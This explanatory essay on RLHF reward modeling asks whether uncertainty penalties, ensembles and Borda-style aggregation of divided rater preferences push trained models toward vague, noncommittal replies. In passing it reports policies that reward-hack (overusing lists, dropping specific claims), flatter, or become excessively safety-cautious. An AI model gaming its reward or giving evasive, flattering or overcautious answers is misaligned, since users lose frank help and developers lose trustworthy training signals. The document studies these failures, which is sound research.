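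*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the method favours an unreliable score. The prompt asks for a brief and practical tip. One of four answers is concise and useful, and scores 8. Another is long, full of bold type and buzzwords, and scores 20 by mistake. The mistake raises the group mean to 9, which gives the good answer an advantage of −0.15 and the bad one +1.66, so training would discourage the better answer.

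Dividing by the group's standard deviation can still hurt a frank reply that a few people love and most mildly dislike. Suppose the frank reply scores 4 a third of the time and −0.5 otherwise, averaging 1, while the noncommittal reply always scores 0.6. In a group with one of each, the higher score always becomes +1 and the lower −1, however large the gap. The frank reply scores lower two times in three, so its average advantage is −1/3 even though its average reward is higher. With four of each in the group, the two kinds come out about even. The frank reply is hurt because its scores are lopsided, and the division shrinks its rare large wins relative to its frequent small losses. If its scores were bell-shaped with the same average and variance, it would still come out ahead.

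### Why similar scores slow learning

The spread of scores across a policy's answers also affects how fast it learns. Reward variance is the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the answers a policy is likely to produce for one prompt, which differs from uncertainty about the score of a single answer. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that low reward variance makes learning slow, even if the reward model ranks every pair of answers correctly. The minimum time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is inversely proportional to the cube root of the variance, so a thousandfold drop in variance makes it ten times longer.

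Each update depends on differences between scores, so the training signal is close to zero when all the likely answers score almost the same. Razin and colleagues showed that the signal also cannot grow quickly from there. Their experiments, on models with up to eight billion parameters, agreed with the theory. In some cases, a policy learned better from an imperfect reward model with widely spread scores than from the true reward.

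This could help an evasive habit persist. If the frank reply always scores 1 and the noncommittal one always scores 0.6, a policy that gives each half the time has a reward variance of 0.04. If it is frank only 1% of the time, the variance is about 0.0016, 25 times lower, and the minimum learning time is nearly three times longer. A policy that starts out evasive would therefore be slow to become frank even under a reward model that scores frank replies higher. But a policy that starts out frank would be equally slow to become evasive, so this effect preserves existing habits and doesn't create new ones.

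### An optimistic and a pessimistic score

Developers can also choose to account for uncertainty. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) derived two ways to replace a score r with a single number when a developer knows only a probability distribution p over its possible values. They call the resulting numbers effective rewards.

The optimistic one starts from the formula for the best policy, which multiplies the old probability of each answer by exp(r/β). If r is uncertain, the developer can average this multiplier over the possible values of r. The effective reward is the fixed score that would give the same multiplier:

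optimistic reward = β log E[exp(r/β)]

Here E is the average over p, and log is the natural logarithm. The exponential function gets steeper as it rises, so a value above the mean raises the average more than a value equally far below the mean lowers it. The result is therefore never below the mean.

The pessimistic one comes from an imagined adversary, who replaces p with a less favourable distribution Q but must pay β × KL(Q ‖ p) for the change. The adversary looks for the Q that minimizes the average reward plus this payment. The best choice multiplies each probability in p by exp(−r/β) and rescales, which shifts weight towards low scores. The minimum is:

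pessimistic reward = −β log E[exp(−r/β)]

This is never above the mean. For a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the average of exp(tr) is exp(tμ + t²σ²/2). Putting t = 1/β into the first formula and t = −1/β into the second gives:

- optimistic reward = μ + σ²/(2β)
- pessimistic reward = μ − σ²/(2β)

For the investor's two replies, the correction is 9/(2β) for the frank one and 0.09/(2β) for the noncommittal one.

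| β | Frank, optimistic | Noncommittal, optimistic | Frank, pessimistic | Noncommittal, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 23.5 | 0.8 | −21.5 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 5.5 | 0.6 | −3.5 | 0.6 |
| 20 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Under the optimistic form, the frank reply scores higher at every β. Under the pessimistic form, the two replies tie when 1 − 4.5/β = 0.6 − 0.045/β, at a β of about 11.1. The noncommittal reply scores higher below that value, and the frank reply scores higher above it.

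At a β of 11.1, optimization is so weak that with exact scores it would raise the probability of the frank reply from 50% to only 51%. So training favors the noncommittal reply wherever it changes the probabilities much, and under the pessimistic form the frank reply never gets above 50.2%. But the threshold depends heavily on the invented spread. If the frank reply's standard deviation were 1 instead of 3, the two replies would tie at a β of about 1.1.

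It also depends on using the same β to limit the policy's movement and to set the adversary's strength. Hahami and colleagues do this for simplicity and note that the two values can differ. A developer could optimize strongly and still apply only a mild correction for uncertainty.

The noise in a score does not determine which form to use, so when the pessimistic form makes a policy avoid uncertain scores, that is a result of the developer's choice. Hahami and colleagues describe the optimistic form as the right use of an uncertain score when robustness is not a concern, and recommend the pessimistic one as a defence against reward hacking. Elsewhere in reinforcement learning, designers often add a bonus for uncertainty to make a system explore. Yu and colleagues describe their own penalty as the reverse of that bonus, because it subtracts the same kind of measurement instead of adding it.

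### Rules for combining several reward models

To apply a correction, a developer needs an estimate of the uncertainty, and a standard reward model gives only a single score. A common solution is an ensemble, a set of reward models that differ in their random starting points. Coste and colleagues compared three ways of combining the scores:

- the mean
- the minimum, which they call worst-case optimization
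- the mean minus λ times the variance, where λ sets the strength of the penalty

Suppose five reward models score the frank reply at −3, −1, 1, 3 and 5, and the noncommittal reply at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The means are 1 and 0.6, as before, and the variances are 8 and 0.08.

| Rule | Frank | Noncommittal | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 0.6 | Frank |
| Minimum | −3 | 0.2 | Noncommittal |
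| Mean − 0.1 × variance | 0.2 | 0.59 | Noncommittal |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance | −3 | 0.56 | Noncommittal |

Hahami and colleagues showed that all three rules are versions of the pessimistic reward. The formula approaches the mean as β becomes very large and the minimum as β approaches zero. When the scores follow a bell curve, it is exactly the mean minus a variance penalty, with λ = 1/(2β).

They also warn that the bell-curve version scores uncertain replies too low when β is small. For the five scores above and a β of 0.2, it gives the frank reply −19, while the exact formula gives −2.7 and no reward model scored the reply below −3. Five models also give a poor estimate of the variance, with a typical error of about 71%.

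Bradley-Terry training fixes only the gaps between scores, so one reward model's scores may all be shifted up or down relative to another's. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out that this makes rules such as taking the minimum score meaningless. They added a term to the training loss that keeps the scores near a common level.

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, measured how much disagreement remains once these shifts cancel out. Their ten reward models scored answers on a scale from 1 to 20. On ordinary chat prompts, the variance of the preferred answer's score averaged 4.22, and the variance of the gap between the preferred and rejected answers' scores averaged 2.37. On reasoning prompts, the figures were 4.71 and 0.09. So nearly all the variance on reasoning prompts had no effect on the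 ranking, while over half remained on chat prompts, which are more like the investor's question. A developer who penalizes the variance of raw scores may therefore be penalizing differences that don't affect which answer ranks higher.

### What pessimism gained

Experiments on pessimism have mostly tested whether it prevents reward hacking. Coste and colleagues used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained five smaller ones to imitate it. They then used the smaller models to pick the best of up to 12,500 answers. The large model scored the ensembles' picks about 30% higher than a single small model's picks, or about 75% higher when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. With the wrong labels, averaging the five scores still led to reward hacking, but taking the lowest score or subtracting a penalty for variance did not.

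In reinforcement learning, the two pessimistic rules reduced reward hacking but needed a small KL penalty to stop it completely. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times stronger, and performance suffered. With wrong labels, disagreement between the reward models grew by only about 20% during training under the variance penalty, compared with 2.5-fold under the mean rule. So a penalty on uncertainty does make a policy avoid uncertain answers, as the second premise requires.

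Eisenstein and colleagues found smaller benefits. They tested ensembles of five reward models on summaries and helpful dialogue, including ensembles whose members differed from the first stage of training onwards. When these more diverse ensembles picked the best of several summaries, their pick beat the starting model's summary 90% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a single reward model. The rule for combining scores made little difference, though the plain mean was usually best or close to it and the minimum did worst. Most of the benefit therefore came from averaging scores, not from pessimism.

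Yu and colleagues measured uncertainty with less computation. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal state on the policy's ordinary answers, and took a large prediction error to mean that an answer was unusual. With 512 candidates, subtracting this error from the score raised accuracy on the school mathematics problems from 71.5% to 81.1%. Much of the improvement came from preferring typical answers, since choosing by familiarity alone gave 80.3%. On BigBench-Hard, familiarity alone gave 22.1%, twice the combined score's 11%.

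In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) made the reward model itself pessimistic. They repeatedly used it to select the best of several answers, then trained it to score those answers lower while still predicting the original human choices. Summaries selected with the resulting model beat human-written ones 39.2% of the time, up from 32.0%.

Banerjee and colleagues studied a different goal, reducing the chance that training leaves the policy worse than it was at the start. In a simulation with three possible answers, that chance was 39% when training ignored the variance of the scores and 0.15% when it used the variance. They designed the example so that the worst answer had the least reliable score. If the best answer did instead, the same caution would make the policy less likely to choose it.

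Their general method makes smaller changes to the probability of an answer when its score is uncertain, rather than subtracting a penalty. With only two possible replies, a frank reply with the higher score would still become more likely, but more slowly. Pan and colleagues likewise give uncertain answers less weight in each GRPO update. By contrast, subtracting a variance penalty can lower the frank reply's score below the other reply's.

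### What too much pessimism costs

If a penalty is too strong, good answers with uncertain scores lose to worse answers with reliable ones. Xu and colleagues describe the result as underestimating good policies, which training then excludes.

Lowering scores when reward models disagree can make them less accurate. In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested several reward models on RewardBench, a standard set of answer pairs with a known better answer. Averaging the scores of five reward models identified the better answer 84.8% of the time. Subtracting half the variance reduced this to 84.0%, and taking the minimum score reduced it to 82.4%, slightly below the 82.9% of a single reward model.

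In Yu and colleagues' tests, final accuracy on the mathematics problems rose from 71.2% with no penalty to 81.0% when the penalty had 80% of the weight, and fell only slightly, to 79.8%, when the reward model's score had no weight. An earlier method kept the whole distribution of selected answers close to the policy's usual output. Yu and colleagues criticize it as too conservative because, although it stopped reward hacking, it rarely did better than ordinary best-of-N with a well-chosen N.

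These losses are in accuracy or general quality. None of these experiments measured whether pessimistic training makes advice vaguer, and mathematics problems could hardly show it, because every solution has to include a definite answer.

But penalizing uncertain scores may make a policy more forthcoming. Sun and colleagues trained one policy with a standard reward model and another with a penalty on uncertain scores. The first policy's win rate peaked at around step 600 and then fell, while the second's kept improving for longer. In the sample replies they compared, the policy trained without the penalty had become excessively concerned with safety, while the one trained with it answered helpfully. These are a few examples rather than a measured rate, but they show that reward hacking can itself produce overcautious replies.

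### When the penalty falls on disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the argument about noncommittal answers. They combined two sets of human comparisons, one in which raters chose the more helpful reply and one in which raters chose the more harmless reply. A reply that helped with a dangerous request could win under one instruction and lose under the other, and the reward model's input did not include which instruction the rater had followed.

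Their reward model predicted a distribution of scores for each reply instead of a single score. The researchers then ranked replies by the 0.01 quantile, the score that a reply should exceed in 99% of cases. This would be about −6 for the investor's frank reply and −0.1 for the noncommittal one.

The reward models were tested on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. Each prompt was paired with one safe reply and one harmful reply.

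| Reward model | Harmful reply preferred | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Predicted distribution, ranked by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Predicted distribution, ranked by 0.01 quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Ranking replies by the low quantile instead of the same model's mean reduced the preference for harmful replies by more than half, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary prompts. A second version, which assumed bell-shaped scores, reduced that preference less, from 30.5% to 20.3%, and lost two points of accuracy.

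This is direct evidence that risk-averse scoring favours the less controversial reply. That was the right result here because the controversial replies were harmful. But the reward model had learned only that judgements of such replies differ, and judgements of a frank warning may differ too. The accuracy figures cover all kinds of helpfulness and do not separate frank replies from evasive ones, so we cannot tell from them whether the scoring also penalises frankness. The experiment tested only the reward model, so it does not show how a policy trained on these scores would behave.

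### Exploits and unpopular corrections

A variance penalty is useful if uncertain scores mostly belong to bad answers, but harmful if they often belong to good answers that people dislike. An exploit and a justified correction get the same penalty if their scores have the same mean and variance.

The methods also measure different things, so they would penalize a frank warning for different reasons.

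| Method | What it measures | When a frank warning would lose points |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble variance (Coste and colleagues) | Differences between reward models trained on the same data | The data contain too few similar warnings to settle the score |
| Low quantile (Siththaranjan and colleagues) | Differences between raters, instructions or moods | Some raters dislike it |
| Prediction error (Yu and colleagues) | Distance from the policy's usual answers | The policy rarely gives such warnings |
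| Overlap between score distributions (Sun and colleagues) | Inconsistent labels and unfamiliar text together | Either of these applies |

Many more comparisons of frank warnings should shrink the penalty from an ensemble, but the low quantile would stay low. Siththaranjan and colleagues state that their method need not settle on a single score even with unlimited data.

The prediction-error method is especially risky for a policy that is already evasive, because it uses the policy's own answers to measure what is normal. If these are mostly warm and vague, a frank correction loses points for being unusual. Familiarity was a good guide on mathematics problems, where typical answers were often correct, but nobody has shown that it is a good guide for advice about money or relationships.

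The disagreement within an ensemble may also respond only weakly to uncertainty. Sun and colleagues reversed a growing share of the labels in the training data, which should make a reward model less certain until half of them are wrong. Their own method's uncertainty estimates followed this pattern, but the ensemble's disagreement did not. Disagreement also rose little on legal questions and on Chinese and Japanese text, which were unlike the training data.

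A variance penalty can also miss a bad answer, because reward models trained on the same data often make the same mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues found that about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies in their dialogue data contained a list. After training, about half of the policy's replies did. All the reward models in the ensemble overvalued lists, so their scores agreed. If raters generally like being agreed with, every reward model trained on their choices could overvalue flattery in the same way. The penalty would then lower the correction's score but not the flattery's. This is an inference from how the penalty works, since the researchers did not test flattery.

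The same researchers also found that text can become less committal under ordinary risk-neutral training, which has no penalty on variance. They trained a policy to write summaries, using a reward model that checked whether the source text supported them. The summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, both with each reward model in the ensemble and with their plain average. A summary with fewer specific claims has fewer that the reward model could mark as unsupported, so its average score rises.

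## When raters disagree, comparisons can favour the compromise answer

When raters disagree, a frank reply can get a lower score even before a model is optimized against that score. A comparison records which answer a rater preferred but not by how much. A reward model turns many such choices, made by people who want different things, into one score per answer. The scores can therefore rank a reply that most people find acceptable above one that does more good on average. They can also do the reverse, depending on which other answers the raters saw.

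### From wins to a ranking

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that Bradley-Terry training on comparisons from raters with different preferences ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average chance of beating the others.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. It assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each answer any score. Training raises an answer's score if the answer wins more often than the scores predict, and lowers it if the answer wins less often. It stops when, for every answer y,

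Borda count of y = average over rivals z of 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(z))))

The left side is y's actual win rate, and the right side is the win rate predicted from its score. The right side rises with r(y), so an answer with a higher Borda count must also have a higher score.

The scores only have to match each answer's overall win rate, so they can be wrong about individual pairs. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with three answers. The last column below comes from fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to the answers' win rates.

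| Answer | Benefit | Average benefit | Borda count | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 to 60% of people, 0 to the rest | 6 | 0.57 | 1.03 |
| B | 3 to 90% of people, 1 to the rest | 2.8 | 0.60 | 1.17 |
| C | 2 to everyone | 2 | 0.33 | 0 |

A beats each of B and C in 60% of comparisons, while B beats C in 90%. A also has by far the highest average, but B gets the highest score because it beats C so reliably. Under the fitted scores, A would beat B only 46% of the time. The Borda counts include a tie between each answer and itself.

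Answer A is what voting theorists call a Condorcet winner, because a majority of raters prefer it to each rival. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists the failure to choose such winners among the known faults that RLHF inherits from Borda count. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation above to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments.

### When the ranking matches average benefit

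When judgements vary in the same way for every answer, an answer with a higher average is more likely to beat any given rival, so Borda count and average benefit rank the answers in the same order. This condition fails when people disagree more about some answers, such as the frank reply, than about others.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also describe the difference in terms of ranks. If each person ranks all the answers from worst to best, an answer's Borda count is its average percentile across those rankings. A move from the 50th to the 60th percentile counts the same whether it saves someone a minute of reading or protects their life savings. Strong likes and dislikes therefore tend to count for less than they would in an average of benefits.

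Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. Information about Pell Grants, a US aid program for low-income students, is very valuable to poorer students and a small nuisance to richer ones. If most of the feedback comes from richer students, training makes the chatbot mention the grants less often. A warning about savings could become less frequent for the same reason if it rescued a few users from ruin and mildly annoyed the rest. But Siththaranjan and colleagues add that if extreme preferences get their full weight, a small group with very strong feelings could determine the answer for everyone.

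A better method of analysing the comparisons could not fully solve the problem. Suppose a bland reply is worth 0 to every rater, and a frank one is worth 3 to half of them and −1 to the other half. The frank reply is worth 1 on average and wins half its comparisons with the bland one. If it were worth 1 to half the raters and −3 to the other half, its average would be −1, but it would still win half its comparisons. A method that uses only the winner of each comparison cannot distinguish the two cases.

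Collecting more information from each rater can help. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons from each rater, instead of one, are enough to recover how preferences are distributed, given some assumptions about the structure of those preferences. How long a rater takes to choose may also indicate how strong their preference is.

Even with perfect data, developers would have to decide how much broad acceptance is worth. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the raters and 1 to the other half. Both average 2, but someone who gives extra weight to the worst-off raters would choose the first.

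### The synthetic experiment

To check the theorem, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model on artificial comparisons between options numbered from 0 to 1. Any option a below 0.8 is worth a to everyone. An option of 0.8 or above is worth 2a or 0 with equal chance, depending on a hidden variable. Its average is still a, so ranking by average benefit puts the options in numerical order, with option 1 at the top.

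The option just below 0.8 beats nearly all the other certain options, which make up 80% of the total. It also beats the variable options, which make up the remaining 20%, in the half of cases where they are worth nothing. Its Borda count is therefore about 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9.

Option 1 beats everything in the half of cases where it is worth 2. In the other half, it loses to the certain options and ties with the variable ones, so its win rate there is 0.1 if a tie counts as half a win. Its Borda count is the average of 1 and 0.1, or 0.55.

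| Option | Value | Average benefit | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | Certain | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| 0.45 | Certain | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Just below 0.8 | Certain | 0.8 | 0.90 |
| 0.8 | 1.6 or 0 | 0.8 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 2 or 0 | 1 | 0.55 |

The option with the highest average therefore ties with an option whose value is certain but less than half as high. In the experiment, standard training learned scores that closely followed the Borda counts and differed from the averages.

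This looks like risk aversion, but the variable options rank in the middle. They win about half their comparisons whether the certain option is good or bad, so they rank below reliably good options, but all of them rank above every certain option below 0.35.

### Weak rivals and strong rivals

The same pattern appears in the investor example. If the scores of two answers follow independent bell curves, the first one wins with probability

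Φ(Δμ / √(σ₁² + σ₂²))

where Δμ is its lead in mean score, σ₁ and σ₂ are the two standard deviations, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Siththaranjan and colleagues use this formula to train one of their reward models. A larger standard deviation makes the fraction smaller and moves the probability towards one half. That hurts an answer with the higher mean and helps one with the lower mean.

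Now suppose raters also see a third reply, with a standard deviation of 0.3. It could be a poor one with a mean of −1, perhaps rude and confused, or a strong one with a mean of 2, perhaps a warning so well explained that hardly anyone resents it.

| | Frank reply | Noncommittal reply |
|---|---|---|
| Wins against each other | 55% | 45% |
| Wins against the poor reply | 75% | Over 99.9% |
| Borda count with the poor reply | 0.65 | 0.72 |
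| Wins against the strong reply | 37% | Under 0.1% |
| Borda count with the strong reply | 0.46 | 0.22 |

When the rival is poor, the noncommittal reply ranks higher, even though it loses to the frank reply more often than it wins. When the rival is strong, the frank reply ranks higher because it sometimes beats the rival, while the noncommittal reply almost never does. These figures are calculated from invented scores, but the pattern follows from the formula. Variance makes an answer win less often when it is ahead of its rivals and more often when it is behind.

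Halpern and colleagues describe Borda count as favouring compromises over polarizing answers, and cite an old criticism that it helps bland answers beat distinctive ones. That is right when the polarizing answer would otherwise come first, but Borda count can also help a polarizing answer that would otherwise come last.

A change in ranking can have a large effect on behaviour. If we fit Bradley-Terry scores to the case with the poor rival, the noncommittal reply scores 0.24 higher than the frank one. If β is 0.2 and the two replies start out equally likely, the trained policy would give the noncommittal reply about 77% of the time.

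Which case is closer to real training depends on the answers that raters compare. In a large pool of competing answers, each either poor or strong, the noncommittal reply ranks above the frank one if more than about 59% are poor. Developers usually take the answers from the model they are training, so a weak model would tend to supply weak competing answers. If so, frank replies should be penalised less as models improve. This is only an inference, and it may not hold because better models may also write better noncommittal replies.

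Near-copies of an answer also affect the ranking. Language models often write the same answer in several wordings, which Halpern and colleagues call approximate clones. Suppose the pool with the poor reply also contains three paraphrases of the noncommittal reply, each with the same mean and standard deviation. The noncommittal replies now mostly face each other and win half of those comparisons, while the frank reply mostly faces replies that it beats 55% of the time. The frank reply moves ahead, with a Borda count of 0.592 against 0.589, even though the raters' preferences haven't changed. Extra copies of the poor reply would instead increase the noncommittal reply's lead.

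Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours. Developers who use it still have to decide which answers count as close.

### A vote with a middle answer

In the previous examples, the answers differed in how much their scores varied, but a compromise can also win because it falls between two opposing views. Suppose 40% of raters want the model to tell the investor to go ahead, 40% want it to advise against going ahead, and 20% want a neutral reply. Both larger groups rank the neutral reply second, and the remaining 20% are evenly split over which of the other two replies is worse.

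The middle reply beats each of the others by 60% to 40%. Its Borda count is 0.6, compared with 0.45 for each of the others. It is also the Condorcet winner, so majority voting on each pair would give the same result. But only one rater in five likes it best, so it would come last if each rater could vote only for their favourite.

The result depends on both larger groups ranking the middle reply second. Some raters may prefer a clear answer they disagree with to one that avoids the question. If more than a quarter of each larger group has this preference, the middle reply loses to both other replies and has the lowest Borda count.

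A middle reply can be specific. It could advise the investor to put in a tenth of their savings and keep the rest. The investor could follow or dispute that advice, and each side may find it easier to accept than the other side's. The vote explains why comparisons can favour a middle position, but not why the reply should be vague.

### What majority labels change

Halpern and colleagues point out that keeping only the majority's choice for each pair replaces Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. In the example with the poor rival, the frank reply wins both contests and comes first. If scores follow independent bell curves, the answer with the higher mean always gets more than half the vote, so majority labels would rank answers by average benefit and remove the penalty on variance.

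But this requires many raters per pair. If three raters each judge the pair independently, the majority will choose the frank reply over the noncommittal one only 58% of the time. The two replies then have almost the same Borda count, about 0.71. With five raters, the frank reply leads by 0.75 to 0.70. Some datasets have only one rater per pair, so the majority label is just that person's choice.

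Majority labels also give no credit to a reply that a minority badly needs if most raters prefer another. In the college example, richer students would outvote poorer ones on every pair that involved the grants, and the labels would contain no record of the disagreement.

Losing that information can make a model too confident. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) documents this in hate-speech classifiers trained on posts that three people had each labelled. The classifiers were overconfident on posts at the boundary between hateful and merely offensive, where the labellers tended to split. The researchers only hypothesise that reward models have the same problem, since they studied one boundary in one dataset. With three labels per post, they also couldn't tell a real difference of opinion from a misreading.

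Another option is to train on the preferences without turning them into scores. Nash learning from human feedback looks for a policy whose answers would win at least half the time against any other policy's. Halpern and colleagues explain that, without a KL penalty, this method chooses the Condorcet winner whenever one exists. It would therefore choose the frank reply in the example with the poor rival, but the middle reply in the vote.

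### How reward models treat divided pairs

The theorem applies to an ideal reward model that can score each answer separately. A real one uses the same parameters for every answer, so a change that improves one score can make another worse. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that some simple reward models of this kind can rank one answer above another even when every rater prefers the second. Other researchers have extended the result to more complex models. A real model's ranking may therefore differ from the Borda ranking, and experiments are needed to find out how reward models behave when raters disagree.

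Zhang and colleagues found that reward models favour one answer about as strongly when raters disagree about a pair as when they agree. The table shows the average probability that their models assigned to the answer they preferred on MultiPref, one of the two datasets, where four people judged each pair.

| Type of pair | Trained on majority labels | Trained on every vote |
|---|---|---|
| Raters agreed on a winner | 0.786 | 0.669 |
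| Most raters called it a tie | 0.663 | 0.580 |
| Raters disagreed | 0.798 | 0.663 |
| Raters strongly disagreed | 0.820 | 0.690 |

A model that had learned how raters vote would give probabilities near 1 when they agree and closer to 0.5 when they disagree. Training on every vote lowered all the probabilities but did not separate the pairs raters agreed on from the pairs they disagreed on. A probability of 0.66 is reasonable for a pair that splits raters two to one, so that model's larger error may be its low confidence when raters all agreed. On the other dataset, HelpSteer2, training on every vote gave 0.718 when raters agreed and 0.678 when they disagreed, a small difference in the right direction.

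These results are evidence against a simple version of the compromise argument. If two opposing answers had about equal support, an ideal reward model would score them about equally, and a middle answer could easily rank above both. In practice, reward models tend to score one opposing answer clearly above the other. A predicted win rate of 0.798 corresponds to a score gap of 1.37. With β at 0.2 and equal starting probabilities, a gap of that size leads the trained policy to give the favoured answer 99.9% of the time.

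But this evidence is limited in two ways. Raters in these datasets disagreed most often about length, so a firm preference may be for a longer answer rather than a bolder one. Zhang and colleagues also compared only two answers at a time, so a middle answer could still have scored higher than both. A direct test would need three answers to the same prompt, two on opposite sides and one in between, with many raters for each pair.

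Suitable data are becoming more common. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses four public datasets with several judgements per comparison, and its experiments include reward models trained on vote shares as well as majority labels.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether reward models could identify the pairs that had strongly divided raters. They treated a small score gap as a sign of disagreement and measured how well this separated divided pairs from the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The standard models they trained scored between 0.44 and 0.49, slightly below chance. A model that predicted both a mean and a variance for each answer reached 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, and predicted preferences about as accurately as the standard models. So far, then, reward models can learn only a little about disagreement from individual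 votes. A developer could use that information to protect contested answers, or to penalize them by optimizing a low quantile of the predicted scores.

AI judges, which developers often use to evaluate models, were just as decisive. On MultiPref, a judge chose a winner in 73.8% of the pairs that divided raters and 73.1% of those they agreed on. But it did not generally favour the less committed answer. When raters had disagreed about whether a model should comply with a request, the judge preferred compliance in 68% of cases and refusal in 18%. Among refusals, it favoured those that suggested a solution over those that only stated that the model couldn't help.

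The judge's scores for ambiguous requests looked more like a preference for compromise. Replies that covered several possible meanings averaged 8.48 out of 10, while replies that asked the user to clarify averaged 6.94. Covering every meaning gives each reader something they wanted, but by adding content rather than removing it.

### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine to write statements that a divided group will approve. If seeking broad approval generally produced empty text, the system's statements should be empty. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it in experiments with 5,734 people in the UK. Groups of about five discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

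Each member first writes a short opinion in private. A language model drafts many possible group statements, and a reward model predicts how each member would rank them. The system combines these rankings in a simulated election. The members then criticize the winning statement, and the language model writes new versions that take their criticisms into account.

According to *Habermas Machine*, an explanatory post on the forum LessWrong, the reward model learns from pairwise preferences with the Bradley-Terry formula. Unlike an ordinary RLHF reward model, it also takes as input the opinion of the person whose ranking it is predicting. As a result, much of the disagreement between members is no longer hidden context. The election uses a voting rule that near-copies of a statement cannot distort.

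The statements took compromise positions. Tessler and colleagues used a text-analysis model to place each opinion and statement on a scale from disagreement to agreement, and 96% of the statements fell within the range of their group's opinions. Minorities made up 29% of group members on average and had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements. After the criticisms, their weight rose to 0.36, more than their share.

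The machine's statements were no vaguer than those people wrote for the same purpose. In one experiment, a member of each group acted as mediator and could earn a bonus for writing the statement the others preferred. Participants chose the machine's statement 56% of the time. A separate panel of 155 people judged the machine's statements clearer and more informative than the human ones, and its ratings of how polarizing they were did not differ significantly. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words compared with 105, which may explain part of the difference in informativeness. Participants still endorsed them more strongly than the human ones after the researchers adjusted for length.

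The LessWrong post describes a session on whether voting should be compulsory. The winning statement mostly opposed compulsory voting but acknowledged some benefits. It recommended that the government invest in ways to raise turnout without coercion, which no participant had proposed. Someone could object that such programs cost too much or don't work, so the statement doesn't meet the definition of a noncommittal answer.

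Participants also preferred the revised statements to the first ones in 64% to 68% of cases. To check that people weren't just favouring later statements, Tessler and colleagues ran another experiment in which some of the later statements came from a version of the system that had not seen the criticisms. Participants ranked these lower than the statements that took the criticisms into account.

However, the comparison with human mediators doesn't show how optimizing for approval affected the text. The mediators were not professionals, and their statements may have been vague too. A better test would compare how informative the same language model's statements are with and without selection for approval. The training also discouraged empty text, because the developers kept only examples that participants had rated above 5 out of 7 for quality. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) describes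 the statements as relatively detailed but not something a government could implement directly.

The size of the group may matter as well. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, a later essay about the system, attributes the statements' high endorsement mostly to the simulated election. It warns that optimizing for endorsement in large groups "might lead to short, bland statements". A writer can answer each person's objection in a group of five, but in a group of a thousand it may be easier to remove every claim that someone objects to.

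The essay suggests dividing 1,000 people into 100 groups of ten, finding common ground within each group, and combining the results in stages. Nobody has yet shown that this keeps the statements informative. Even with five raters, predicting approval is harder for an ordinary reward model than for the Habermas Machine, because the reward model isn't given any rater's opinions.

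## What the KL penalty and mode collapse add

Mode collapse occurs when a policy's output concentrates on one or a few kinds of answer. Ordinary training can cause it without any penalty on variable scores, though it can look like risk aversion when a model gives nearly every user the same gentle, empty reply. Rafailov and colleagues describe the KL penalty as a safeguard against collapse, but it offers only weak protection at the strengths developers commonly use. Which answer comes to dominate depends on small differences in reward and on how likely the reference policy is to give each answer.

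### Repeated answers and steady ratings

Mode collapse means that a policy's outputs vary little, whereas risk aversion concerns how much the ratings of an answer vary. A policy could give every investor the same frank warning and get very different ratings, because some users loved the warning and others resented it. Another policy could reassure investors in many different ways and get the same lukewarm rating each time.

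The variance of the ratings a policy receives is the average variance in the ratings of each reply plus the variance between the replies' mean scores. For the policy that gives the frank reply 88% of the time and the noncommittal one 12%, with standard deviations of 3 and 0.3, the first part is 0.88 × 9 + 0.12 × 0.09, or about 7.93. The second is only 0.02, because the means are just 0.4 apart. Mode collapse removes only the second part. The total variance rises to 9 if this policy collapses onto the frank reply and falls to 0.09 if it collapses onto the noncommittal one.

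Models also collapse onto a few answers where no answer is safer than another. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) had 20 models write 44,782 stories in four languages. With ordinary prompts, two characters picked at random from one model's stories shared a name 7.3% of the time on average, and names such as Elara and Elias recurred. Raters are unlikely to disagree about a rarer name, so rater disagreement can't easily explain this repetition. The paper cites work that traced stories about Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in the data used to fine-tune an open model.

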